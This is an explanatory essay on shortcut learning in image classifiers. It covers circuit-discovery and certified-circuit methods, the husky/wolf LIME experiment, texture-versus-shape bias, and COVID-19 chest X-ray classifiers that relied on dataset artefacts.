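*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts ACDC to vision transformers. Its method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), treats each attention head and MLP block as a node. An edge represents one node's contribution, through the residual stream, to a later node's input. All the heads in a layer share one input node, which reduces the number of candidate edges by roughly the number of heads per layer.

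For each class, the method uses 128 photographs that the network already classifies correctly. A segmentation program outlines the object, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. The original photograph $x$ is the clean picture and the filled one, $\tilde{x}$, is the corrupted picture. If $r_u$ is what node $u$ adds to the residual stream, a later node $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big],$$

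where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The program starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time, removing those whose removal hardly changes the logit of the target class.

On ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits had near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. They had about a tenth as many edges as equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the strongest alternative, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Vi-CD is slower because it has to patch every edge at least once.

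Żukowska and colleagues measure faithfulness as accuracy on photographs of the target class, not with the ratio above, so a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would get a perfect score for that class. But when they merged the circuits for two classes, the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training, which is some evidence that their circuits are not this trivial.

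The nodes in a Vi-CD circuit are also whole heads and blocks, so the circuit shows where information travels but not what it represents. If a circuit for wolves contained an edge that carries information about snow, a researcher would still have to find out that the information was about snow. Circuits from cross-layer transcoders use learned features as nodes instead.

### The comparison picture decides whether snow can appear

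When Vi-CD removes a wolf from a snowy photograph, it leaves the snow in place. An edge that carries only information about the snow therefore has the same value for the original and edited pictures, so patching it changes nothing and Vi-CD drops it from the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues note this and consider it an advantage because it steers the circuits towards the object. But it also means that a wolf circuit with no snow features is not evidence that the classifier ignores snow.

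The circuit can even pass the accuracy test with the help of snow. Edges outside the circuit carry their values from the corrupted picture, and that picture still contains the snow. Suppose a classifier's wolf score is the sum of 2 points from an edge that responds to the animal and 3 points from an edge that responds to snow. On a photograph of a wolf in snow, the score is 5. How faithful each edge appears, as a circuit on its own, depends entirely on the comparison picture:

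| Comparison picture | Its score | Faithfulness of the animal edge | Faithfulness of the snow edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf removed, snow kept | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf kept, snow replaced with grass | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wolf removed, snow replaced with grass | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the animal edge appears to explain the score perfectly, although most of the score comes from snow. The calculation is correct, but it only identifies which edges account for the difference in score between a wolf in snow and snow without a wolf.

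In a real network, the snow signal may not cancel completely. Replacing the wolf with background adds snow to the image, which could slightly change an edge that tracks the amount of snow. Snow might also raise the wolf score only when it lies beneath an animal. Removing the wolf would then switch off that combined signal, and the edge carrying it could stay in the circuit. Vi-CD is therefore most likely to miss the simplest kind of reliance on snow, where snow raises the wolf score whether or not an animal is present.

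Vi-CD also uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly, so it would look for a husky circuit without using any husky that the network mistook for a wolf because of the snow. Someone looking for a shortcut would most like to explain those mistakes.

### Finding and suppressing misleading text

Vi-CD can find a distracting cue if that cue differs between the two pictures. CLIP models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone puts a misleading word on a picture and the model classifies the picture by the word instead of the object. To find the responsible circuit in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Żukowska and colleagues used the picture with text as the clean picture and the same picture without text as the corrupted one. The object is in both pictures, so comparing them isolates the effect of the text.

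They then used the circuit for steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without text. The average gave a direction associated with the text, and they subtracted the part of the component's activation along that direction.

With large text on the picture, the model named the misleading word 39.1% of the time before steering and 2.8% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.0% on the attacked pictures and fell from 57.0% to 55.8% on pictures without text. These are averages over 13 words that Żukowska and colleagues had chosen because attacks using them worked.

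The steering strength was chosen to cut the attack's success by 90%, so the fall to 2.8% is less informative than how little accuracy the model lost. The loss was larger for text around the border of the picture, with accuracy on pictures without text falling from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit reduced the attack's success only after the model's accuracy had deteriorated badly. This supports the claim that the circuit carries the text signal and that the effect doesn't come from general damage to the model.

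Rajaram and colleagues had earlier removed a text circuit from CLIP. They tested it on pictures of red and green traffic lights with the name of the opposite colour written on them. Cutting 6% of the edges in one layer raised accuracy from 3% to 87%, though this was a single task with a small set of pictures.

The corresponding experiment for snow would pair each photograph of a wolf in snow with an edited version showing the same wolf on grass. Edges that carry the snow signal to the wolf score would show a difference between the two versions and could enter the circuit. Researchers would have to suspect snow before designing this experiment, just as they would before building a test set that varies only that cue.

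### Different runs give different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class, using a different set of 128 photographs each time. The edges of two circuits for the same class had an intersection over union of 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89. For the same class, 34.5% of all edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start from attention heads were the least stable. Using more photographs made the circuits more consistent.

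Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, with several partly overlapping circuits able to do the same job. That fits the case where either ears or snow is enough for the full wolf score. A program that tests edges one at a time removes whichever of the two it tests first, because the other still gives the full score, and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful, but which feature it contains depends on the order of the tests and can also change with a small change in the photographs.

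Some of the variation may also be noise. One borderline decision changes the network in which the program tests the next edge, so small differences can grow. Either way, an edge's absence from a single extracted circuit is weak evidence that the edge doesn't matter.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove this instability. Their method can be added to almost any extraction program and works as follows:

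1. Start with a set of pictures of one concept, such as 50 photographs of one ImageNet class.
2. Make 1,000 random subsets by deleting each picture with probability $p$.
3. Extract a circuit from every subset, and count how often each component is included.
4. Keep a component if its chance of inclusion is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its chance of exclusion is above $\tau$. In all other cases, abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

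A statistical test allows for the limited number of subsets. The method then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the decisions to keep or exclude components would stay the same after any $r$ changes to the set of pictures. A change can add, delete or replace one picture, and the radius $r$ is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.7$, so $r = 5$. But deleting 90% of 50 photographs leaves an average of five, which is very little to extract a circuit from. For their main vision results, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$, which leaves about 20 photographs and gives a radius of 1. Larger radii worked well with more pictures, and with 1,000 per class they reached a radius of 59.

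In these experiments, the components were channels in a ResNet-101, and the underlying method kept the channels with the highest relevance scores. To test a circuit, the researchers set all other channels to zero at the end of each of the network's four main blocks. They report the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy:

| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary and certified |
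|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70%, 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40%, 34% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate, but their accuracy doesn't show that they are faithful to the network. The network is wrong on about 93% of ImageNet-A, and a faithful circuit would reproduce those mistakes. The certified circuits probably score higher because the researchers test each one only on pictures of its own class. Removing channels that support other classes makes a wolf circuit more likely to answer "wolf" for any picture, and the test doesn't penalise that. ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no label a circuit could give would be correct, yet the certified circuits still had an "accuracy" of 98% on it.

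The size of the improvement also depends on the underlying method. With channels ranked by activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80% to 82%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the gains were at most about two percentage points.

The evidence on stability is stronger. When Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds, the certified circuits for a class had an average overlap of 0.97. A majority vote over the same 1,000 subsets gave considerably lower accuracy, so the strict threshold does more than average out noise.

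### A reliable shortcut is also stable

Anani and colleagues go further and claim that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". Their examples make this plausible for some cues. In the circuit for African crocodiles, certification kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. For digital watches, most of the neurons it dropped respond to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. If only some photographs in a class contain a cue, its importance will vary between random subsets, so the method will tend to abstain.

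A shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the intended concept, may be present in nearly all of them. Here the choice of comparison picture doesn't hide it, because zeroing a channel removes its snow signal along with everything else. Suppose the underlying method selects a snow channel whenever most of the pictures in a subset show snow. What certification does then depends on how many of the 50 wolf photographs show snow:

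- If 25 do, snow is in the majority in roughly half of the subsets, so the method abstains and the channel drops out.
- If 48 do, every subset of five or more pictures has a snowy majority. Smaller subsets are extremely rare when the average size is 20, so the method certifies the channel.
- If all 50 do, the channel is selected every time.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the set of photographs. With a radius of 1, replacing one wolf in snow with a wolf on grass would leave 47 snowy pictures out of 50, and the snow channel would stay in the circuit. The theorem proves that the circuit is stable under such changes, but this stability doesn't show whether a channel detects the animal's ears or the ground it usually stands on. The snow channel's place in the certified circuit is more secure when snow accompanies wolves more consistently.

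A better check would be to extract the circuit again from photographs of wolves without snow. Anani and colleagues did something similar with four other image collections, including one that shows objects in unfamiliar settings. Certified circuits from ImageNet generally overlapped more with the new circuits than ordinary circuits did. But a certified circuit in the ResNet-101 contains about 1,300 channels, so one snow channel could appear or disappear with almost no effect on the overlap. To detect that change, a researcher would need to check which channels changed and what they respond to.

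## What makes a feature a shortcut

Suppose a snow channel keeps its place in the wolf circuit however someone extracts it. Whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is for and where people will use it. A shortcut feature meets three conditions:

1. It predicts the label in the training data.
2. It is no part of the intended concept, which is the distinction the classifier's makers want it to draw.
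3. The prediction fails under conditions that the classifier will meet.

This definition follows the 2020 paper in which Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on stars and moons. They sort decision rules by which pictures the rules work on. A useless rule fails even on the training pictures. An overfitted rule works on those but fails on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut works on both sets but fails on pictures from a different source, where the intended rule still works.

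### Dropping each condition in turn

A feature that fails the first condition is noise. Every star picture and every moon picture contains white pixels, so a rule that answers "star" whenever it finds one is no better than guessing, and training doesn't reinforce it. Features learned by overfitting also fail the condition, though less obviously. If a broken branch appears in the corner of one wolf photograph, a large network can use it to classify that photograph correctly, but the branch won't help with any other photograph. The first condition therefore has to hold for the source as a whole, not only for the training photographs.

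A wolf's muzzle meets the first and third conditions, because it predicts the label and the prediction fails when the wolf faces away from the camera. But it isn't a shortcut, since it is part of what makes the animal look like a wolf. Relying on the muzzle is still a weakness, which can be fixed by adding photographs of wolves from behind, whereas fixing a reliance on snow requires breaking the link between the animal and its background.

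Without the third condition, every useful cue outside the animal would count as a shortcut. A camera above one pasture only shows cows on grass, so relying on the grass causes a classifier no errors there. If someone moves the camera to a beach, the grass becomes a shortcut, even though the network's weights haven't changed. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera and compression traces that people can't see, likewise argues that the harm depends on whether the correlation stays stable. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that misclassified cows on a beach, and one that labelled a green hillside without any animals "herd of grazing sheep". People also recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less when those surroundings are missing.

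### Legitimate context

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the concept a label is meant to capture, which isn't stored anywhere in the network. Snow is good evidence for "ski resort" because it is part of what people mean by the words, but it isn't part of what they mean by "wolf". Suppose a scene-and-animal classifier has a snow channel in its last layer with a weight of 0.8 to each of these labels. The two connections do the same arithmetic. Ablating the channel can show that both scores depend on it, but not that the dependence is legitimate for "ski resort" and a shortcut for "wolf".

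The intended concept can be hard to pin down. A harness is a shortcut if a classifier's makers want it to recognize the Siberian husky breed, but it is fair evidence if they want it to recognize working sled dogs. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people train a network instead. The intended solution also isn't always the rule a person would use. The makers of a medical classifier may hope that it finds signs of disease that doctors miss, so an unfamiliar feature isn't automatically a shortcut.

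The second condition is easier to apply to a particular feature than to state in general. Few people could define a wolf by its appearance, but nearly everyone would agree that snow isn't part of the definition.

### Two models that agree on every training photograph

A small constructed example shows why a training set can leave the matter open. Let $w$, $h$ and $s$ be 1 if a photograph shows a wolf's face, a husky's face and snow, and 0 if it doesn't. Two models compute the wolf score minus the husky score:

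$$A = w - h + 3s - 1.5, \qquad B = 3w - 3h.$$

A positive result means "wolf". In the training photographs, every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass, with equal numbers of each.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model A with $s$ held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Husky on grass | −2.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Husky in snow | 0.5 (wrong) | −3 | −1 |
| Wolf on grass | −0.5 (wrong) | 3 | 1 |

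Both models are always right on the first two rows, which are the only kinds of photograph in the training set. Their scores differ slightly, but scores on these rows can't show whether a model uses snow, because a model that computed $2.5w - 2.5h$ would match A's scores exactly on both rows without using it. As with the stars and moons, more photographs of the same kinds can't distinguish the models. We can distinguish them by their weights, because A has a weight of 3 on snow and B has none.

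The last column shows a mean ablation, which sets $s$ to 0.5, its average over the training photographs. A is then right on all four rows, so it had the information it needed to tell the animals apart, and snow was overriding it. With zero ablation, A becomes $w - h - 1.5$, which is −0.5 for a wolf and −2.5 for a husky, so the model calls every animal a husky. It gets the wolves wrong because the constant of −1.5 is there to balance an average amount of snow, and zeroing $s$ removes the snow term but leaves the constant. Seen alone, this result could wrongly suggest that the model can't recognise wolves without snow.

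Model A also has a working connection from wolf faces to the wolf score, but snow affects the score more. The model's scores for the two training photographs differ by 5 points, with 2 due to the faces and 3 to the snow.

This comparison depends on the detectors being labeled correctly. If the detector labeled "husky face" actually responded to grass, B would also be relying on a shortcut, but its weights would look the same.

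### Why training tends to find the easier feature

Nothing so far explains why training should produce A. Because $w$ and $s$ always have the same value on the training photographs, gradient descent would give them equal weights if it started with the three detectors already in place and all the weights at zero.

A real network has to build its detectors, and some take more building than others. Snow is often a large pale area, which a few early weights can pick out, while a wolf's face takes several layers. The network is therefore likely to have a usable snow signal first. For one photograph, gradient descent changes the last-layer weight on feature $i$ in proportion to

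$$y\,(1-p)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's activation, $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $y$ is 1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so the factor $1-p$ is 0.5. Once snow alone gives the correct class a lead of 2.5, the factor is 0.076, less than a sixth of what it was. The same factor scales the changes to the earlier weights that would have to form the face detector. By the time a face detector could be useful, there is little error left for it to correct.

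The strength of a signal also matters. Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and receives two perfectly correlated signals, a snow signal that ranges from −3 to 3 and a face signal that ranges from −1 to 1. The snow weight grows three times as fast as the face weight, and each unit of it moves the score three times as far, so snow supplies nine tenths of the score. This agrees with theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the data.

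Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the idea on pictures in which they controlled every cue. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They first measured how well a linear classifier could read each property from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of the properties predicted equally well, and the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers of AlexNet, shape became harder to read than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

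A second experiment tested whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more reliable hard one. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single weighted sum could extract the easy feature from the first half of the list, while the hard feature, in the second half, required an "exclusive or" calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout the experiment, but the network already preferred the easy feature when it matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. Measuring only what the network represented would not have been enough, because they could read the easy feature from the network fairly well even when it was useless for the task.

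Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference for simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many cut-offs it takes to separate the classes. A simple feature needs one. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate in bands, so a feature with seven bands needs six. One dataset had a simple feature that could classify 95% of examples correctly and 49 seven-band features that could each classify all of them. Six networks trained on it all reached 94 to 95% accuracy on test data, and fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, so its presence had lowered accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data.

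The same study also used pictures of a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. GoogLeNet and three newer networks classified every picture correctly from the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. GoogLeNet was right 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone, so it could have used them. But the digit was slightly more reliable than the photograph, so the slab experiment is better evidence that networks use simpler features over more reliable ones.

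Shah and colleagues also proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on one simple feature and one three-band feature that both predict the label perfectly, the weights on the simple feature end up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature hardly move from their starting values. Two standard ways of making classifiers more robust, combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, didn't get the networks to use the complex features on these datasets.

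The theorem covers a very small network, and most of the experiments use artificial data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that shortcuts in real photographs are usually the simple features. Later work has added evidence but has not settled the question. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) again used coloured and textured shapes and found that complexity is only one of several influences on what a network represents. Stojnić and colleagues used real photographs, varying how strongly ImageNet's classes correlated with compression settings. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the networks were to compression. That looks more like model A, which uses both kinds of feature, than like the all-or-nothing reliance in the slab experiments.

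### The dispute over texture and shape

The preference for shape over texture in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures contrasts with the well-known claim that networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted each picture into one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

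The training data accounted for much of this, and the same design can learn to use shape when texture doesn't help. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with the right class among its top five guesses for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary pictures.

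Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test, and two of their objections bear directly on the networks' results. The texture images carried colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, and the method also spread the texture over the background, which gave it more area than the shape. A third objection applies only to the human results, because people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

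Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy survives. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. These are the shares of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Shape, 3 × 3 shuffle | Shape, 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
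| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture. The large drop from fine shuffling supports this conclusion, but the comparison is uneven. By their own measurements on ImageNet pictures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can leave artefacts.

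The two tests also measure different things. The first measures which cue determines the network's answer when the cues conflict, and the second measures how much performance drops when one cue is weakened. If either texture or shape is enough for the right answer, weakening texture barely reduces performance, yet texture might still determine the answer in a conflict. The 2025 results are good evidence against the simple claim that convolutional networks ignore shape, but they don't rule out a real texture preference in the conflict pictures. Both groups found that training can change a network's preferences substantially. Burgert and colleagues also found that preferences differ by field, with networks relying more on colour in medical images and on texture in aerial and satellite images.

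None of this makes texture a shortcut. An elephant's skin is part of how elephants look, so texture meets the second condition only if the classifier's makers want it to go by shape. A network that goes by skin alone uses a real feature of elephants but ignores the others.

### COVID-19 and the origin of the X-ray

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, so predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as snow predicts "wolf" in the constructed example.

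DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this set-up with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital and 408 positive ones, mainly from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Networks trained on this mixture did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Some of the Spanish patients who tested positive may have had nothing visible in their lungs, which would make their X-rays harder to classify, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only the cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

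To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and the shoulders. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from one pair of X-rays, so they show that the network used the markers but not how much it used them on average.

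Collecting both classes from one region didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where the positives and negatives still came from two separate repositories, also did well on their own test set and badly on the other. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 collections for particular shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. A review a year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason and warns that more data doesn't necessarily help.

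Even the performance that the networks kept in Spain may not have come from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so a classifier could use sex there if more men than women had the disease. A classifier that relies on such cues can pass a test at a second hospital and fail at another, so one successful external test is weak evidence that the third condition doesn't apply.

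It is harder to say whether a patient's age is a shortcut. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that a system might infer COVID-19 from signs of old age, and that this shortcut "is not wrong per se" because the disease was more common in older patients. Age is legitimate context if the makers want the best overall estimate of a patient's risk, but not if they want a reading of the lungs for a doctor to combine with what she already knows. If being old doubles the odds of the disease, a doctor who doubles the odds for age without knowing that the classifier has already done so will end up with odds twice as high as they should be.

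## The husky and wolf experiment

In a well-known example of a shortcut in image classification, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice. People often misreport the experiment as an accident, in which the researchers thought they had trained a good classifier and later discovered that it recognised snow.

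### A classifier built to be bad

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on the photographs' activations in the first max-pooling layer of a pre-trained Inception network, without using the later layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a channel's grid. A logistic regression turns one weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

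They then ran the classifier, which they had intentionally trained to be bad, on 60 other photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

A 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk leaves this out. In it, a network meant to learn the difference between dogs and wolves learned snow and grass instead. The article is quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a similar story about a network that supposedly learned the weather instead of tanks. Even the University of California, Irvine (UCI) account of a talk by Singh himself describes a student's classifier that "seemed to work—at first".

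The experiment tested people and an explanation method, so it is poor evidence about how often classifiers learn shortcuts when their makers are trying to avoid them. The same paper has a better example of an accidental shortcut, in a text classifier. A classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was right 94% of the time on held-out messages, but only 57.3% of the time on web pages about the same subjects. It relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages; 99% of those messages were about atheism.

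### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the classifier's behaviour around one picture with a simple weighted sum, and it needs only the classifier's answers, not its weights. For a picture that the classifier labels "wolf", it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME by default uses an algorithm called quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position.
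2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the recorded probabilities from which superpixels are visible, using at most $K$ superpixels.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive weights.

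Let $x$ be the original picture and $z$ an altered copy, and let $z'$ be a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability and $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ is the weighted sum, LIME's explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

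Here $D$ is the distance between the two pictures, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ is zero if at most $K$ superpixels have nonzero weights, and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of $K$ superpixels would take too long, so LIME chooses the set with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen superpixels by least squares.

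For example, suppose a picture of a husky has three superpixels, the face and two patches of snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if at least one patch of snow is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Greying out one patch doesn't change the probability, so a test that removed one region at a time would miss the snow. LIME also includes copies in which both patches are grey. If it fits a linear model with a constant term to all eight combinations, weighted equally, each patch of snow gets a weight of 0.4 and the face gets 0. The fit isn't exact, since it predicts 1.1 for the unaltered picture instead of 0.9.

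The weights predict how much the classifier's probability will change when words are deleted, so someone can check them by deleting the words. In an example from the 2016 blog post *LIME*, a classifier assigns a message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and two header words have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.31 (0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12), and the actual result is close to that.

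The method can explain a prediction only by pointing to regions of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it therefore can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere in the picture. The explanation also depends on how the picture is divided into regions. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared quickshift with three other algorithms on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly between algorithms. Quickshift's areas agreed least with those a person had marked as relevant.

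### The same 27 people, before and after

Twenty-seven people with graduate-level training in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each participant had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

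Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The first 12 had also suggested other patterns, and participants were much more certain afterwards that snow was a determining factor.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise in mentions of snow. Only two people failed to mention snow at the end, so at most two dropped the idea, while at least 13 adopted it. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than three times in 1,000. Chance could more easily explain the fall in trust. A change at least this large in either direction would occur by chance between 2 and 9 times in 100, depending on how many people changed their minds each way.

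A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Participants answered the same question about the same photographs twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without any help. The pattern was easy to spot because the rule "snow means wolf" matched all ten of the classifier's answers, including its two mistakes. Twelve people had already worked this out from the answers alone. A second group who saw the ten photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the rise was due to LIME.

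The experiment also included no good classifier for comparison. Participants were right to lose trust in this one, but explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result.

### What the classifier could detect

Inception's first max-pooling layer has 64 channels of 56 by 56 activations, or 200,704 numbers. If the regression used all of them, its logit for "wolf" against "husky" was

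$$z = b + \sum_k \sum_p w_k(p)\,a_k(p),$$

where $a_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$. As a circuit, this is a single layer of weights on the edge and colour detectors of Inception's first layer.

Each of those activations depends on a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels. The classifier adds up their contributions, so it cannot respond to a combination such as snow beneath an animal. Unlike the BagNets, which score every patch in the same way, this classifier has separate weights for each position, so it could count a pale area at the bottom of the picture and ignore one at the top.

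The classifier therefore couldn't represent snow as such. "Snow" is the viewer's name for a pale region in the photograph. White sand with the same colour and texture would produce nearly the same activations, and so nearly the same answer. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for this in their description, "snow (or light background at the bottom)".

Many different sets of 200,704 weights would fit twenty photographs perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero produces weights that are a weighted sum of the training photographs' activations. In effect, the regression compares a new picture, position by position, with a blend of the wolf photographs and a blend of the husky photographs. Snow fills much the same area in each wolf photograph, so it remains visible in the blend, but muzzles and ears appear in different places and blur together. Inception's later layers have detectors for snouts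 and fur that respond wherever the animal is, so a classifier that used those layers might have relied more on the animal. The choice of layer probably helped make the classifier bad, along with the choice of photographs.

A later reconstruction shows an effect similar to this blending. In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) trained a logistic regression on the raw pixel values of 20 new photographs with the same bias. For a wolf in snow, LIME highlighted the wolf's brown leg as well as white areas in the lower half of the picture. Most of the training photographs of wolves had a brown part of the animal at about that position. The classifier was right on only 7 of 10 test photographs with the same bias, and guessing would get at least 7 right about one time in six.

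### Where the classifier looks and what it responds to

LIME's explanation shows where in the picture the evidence is, but we need the classifier's weights to see which property counts as evidence. Since the logit is a sum, we could add up the snowy region's contributions separately for each channel and see whether paleness, a colour contrast or a lack of edges raised the wolf score. Ribeiro and colleagues published the highlighted regions but not the weights.

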